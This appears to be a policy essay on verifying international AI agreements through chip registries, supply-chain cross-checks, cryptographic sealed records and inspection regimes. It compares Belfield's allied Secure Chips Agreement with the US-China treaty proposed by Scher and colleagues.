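Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading Ascend chip in 2026. If an outside estimate of that output were wrong by a third, the error would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1% of the world's stock. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips failed testing at the factory, because a factory could report good chips as scrap. Most chipmakers closely guard that failure rate as a commercial secret.

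Component sales offer a second check. Suppose a type of AI chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and its maker has bought 8 million stacks. If the maker reports only 500,000 chips, it has to account for the other 4 million stacks. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor memory production as well as the making, testing, packaging and assembly of the chips. This check is weaker if a country makes its own memory and hides that output too.

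### An international body as record-keeper

A register of individual chips would make missing ones easier to trace, because each serial number would lead to a last known owner. But if it were stolen, it would also be more useful to sanctions officials than any other list. An international body could keep the entries itself and tell each government only whether the other's chip records balanced. This comes close to what the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls an ideal scheme, which would prove that a rival is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

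The body running the registry doesn't need to be able to read every entry. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* describes a way to link sealed entries in a chain so that inspectors can follow individual warheads. A registry could follow chips the same way, adding a sealed entry when a chip goes from the factory to a server maker and another when it goes on to a cloud company.

The nuclear scheme adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. These proofs are a cryptographic counterpart to the information barriers that physicists designed for warheads. For example, a country could prove that its sealed entries added up to fewer than 2 million chips without opening any entry. But the proof would not account for chips that the country had never entered.

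Taiwan would need a special arrangement, and the nuclear system already has one. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories. Beijing has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for decades, though TSMC's records matter far more to the AI race than Taiwan's reactors do to the nuclear balance.

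Washington's opposition to global governance of AI would be harder to overcome.

### Belfield's allied register

A register shared among allies would not need a global body. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would develop in four phases.

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report transfers to a registry. Reports from just six companies would be enough to start with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
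2. Members establish a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a chip that goes missing. Auditors make random checks on suppliers and data centres.
3. Members require security features on new chips, which could include location verification and limits on joining chips into large clusters.
4. Members refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries that do not follow the safety rules of a new international AI agency.

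Countries that comply with the agreement would get access to chips, and those that break it would lose that access. Belfield argues that this would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Random audits should be enough to catch violations because a data centre for the most advanced AI needs so many chips that anyone building one secretly would have to divert chips repeatedly.

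Reports from the six companies would be a good start on tracking AI chip production but would be less useful for tracking ownership, because Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX own or run large stocks of AI chips and are not among the six. Nvidia could report the first sale of each chip, but not what resellers did with it afterwards.

Belfield expects the AI agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to export controls and allied fears of espionage. Belfield concedes that the chip agreement could increase tension with China, but argues that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips. That offer looks less attractive than it did in 2024. Beijing has since held up purchases of H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, and Huawei has become the largest source of AI computing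 power in China. Belfield had expected Chinese self-sufficiency to take years, if not decades.

Some friendly countries might object too. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that could resent new conditions. He also expects critics to call the agreement unfair, as they call the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair.

### A treaty led by the two rivals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes putting the United States and China in charge from the beginning. The two countries would form an executive council that decides by consensus. Either could veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates inspections.

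Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types and quantities, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but many smaller clusters would have to move.

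Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the largest clusters first. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the remaining clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years, so the first registers would probably be incomplete.

The technical body would monitor the chips continuously and could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If it could not confirm that chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

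This design would reassure each side the most about the other, but it would also reveal the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could leak sensitive information, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead in AI. Their possible tools include remote deactivation, which would let the executive council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. After the H20 dispute, Beijing would be very unlikely to accept this without control over its design.

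A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that year. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they readily found in earlier treaties. The requirement might discourage a casual exit, but a government determined to build more powerful AI would probably refuse to comply, much as Russia stopped sending New START data while the treaty was still in force.

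They do not expect governments to accept the whole treaty at once. In one hypothetical sequence, the two countries would first track their own chips and make limited declarations, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres involved. Tests of inspection methods and limits on training would come later. Sealed declarations could help the countries move from the first step to the second, because each side could commit to a full list before showing any of it.

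### Which tools are ready

The simplest parts of these schemes already work. Hash functions are in everyday use, and inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. But Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. One promising device, a secure processor added beside an existing chip, would probably take less than two years to design and test before installation.

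Secure features inside the chips may take longer. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate of two to five years for versions that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Cruder versions might take only months. In 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress, so they still expected the more secure versions to take another two to five years.

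*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification and finds that researchers must make significant progress on the problems it lists before states can rely on the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements, assuming unfavourable technical and political conditions to make its conclusions more robust. It points out that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can verify it, so slow progress on verification tools may discourage negotiations.

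Amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for government support for this work. It argues that verification would let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. It traces the field to a paper published a month before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Published work from 2026 describes more plans than trials. In September, Avellar and Grunewald still classed signal-delay checks as "novel", meaning that export enforcement did not yet use them. They rated these checks effective and unintrusive, and on-site inspections effective but invasive, so the less intrusive method is also the less proven one. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

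A registry of where AI chips are and who owns them could begin well before a registry of how they are used. To register use, governments would have to either accept inspectors at the sites for several years or switch off chips whose work they could not check.

### Allies first or rivals first

Belfield argues for starting with allies largely on practical grounds. The allies that dominate chipmaking could start recording chips without waiting for China. Waiting would make the later accounts harder to balance, because more chips would leave factories without a record. The nuclear system also developed gradually. The IAEA began work in 1957, but its model agreement on inspections followed only in the early 1970s.

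The main objection is that China would see a register designed by its rivals as a better way to enforce export controls. China joined the IAEA, which other countries had built, but on terms that let it choose which sites to open to inspectors. Washington could not accept those terms for AI chips.

Scher and colleagues would start the registry with the United States and China because each mainly fears a secret project by the other, and a registry of allies alone cannot resolve that fear. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also expect nearly every other country to join once Washington and Beijing agree. But starting with these two would require the governments with the most to hide to disclose first, and another dispute over Taiwan could stop the talks for years while factories kept producing chips.

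The two approaches are easier to combine for factory records than for inspections. The allies could record TSMC's output now while Beijing recorded Huawei's. Both sides would publish codes in the same format and keep the entries sealed, so neither would learn much at first. If they later reached an agreement, they could open the old entries and compare them with the accounts of companies that supplied memory and machinery. A government could seal false figures from the start, but it would have to keep them consistent with its suppliers' books for years, without knowing which entries it might have to open.
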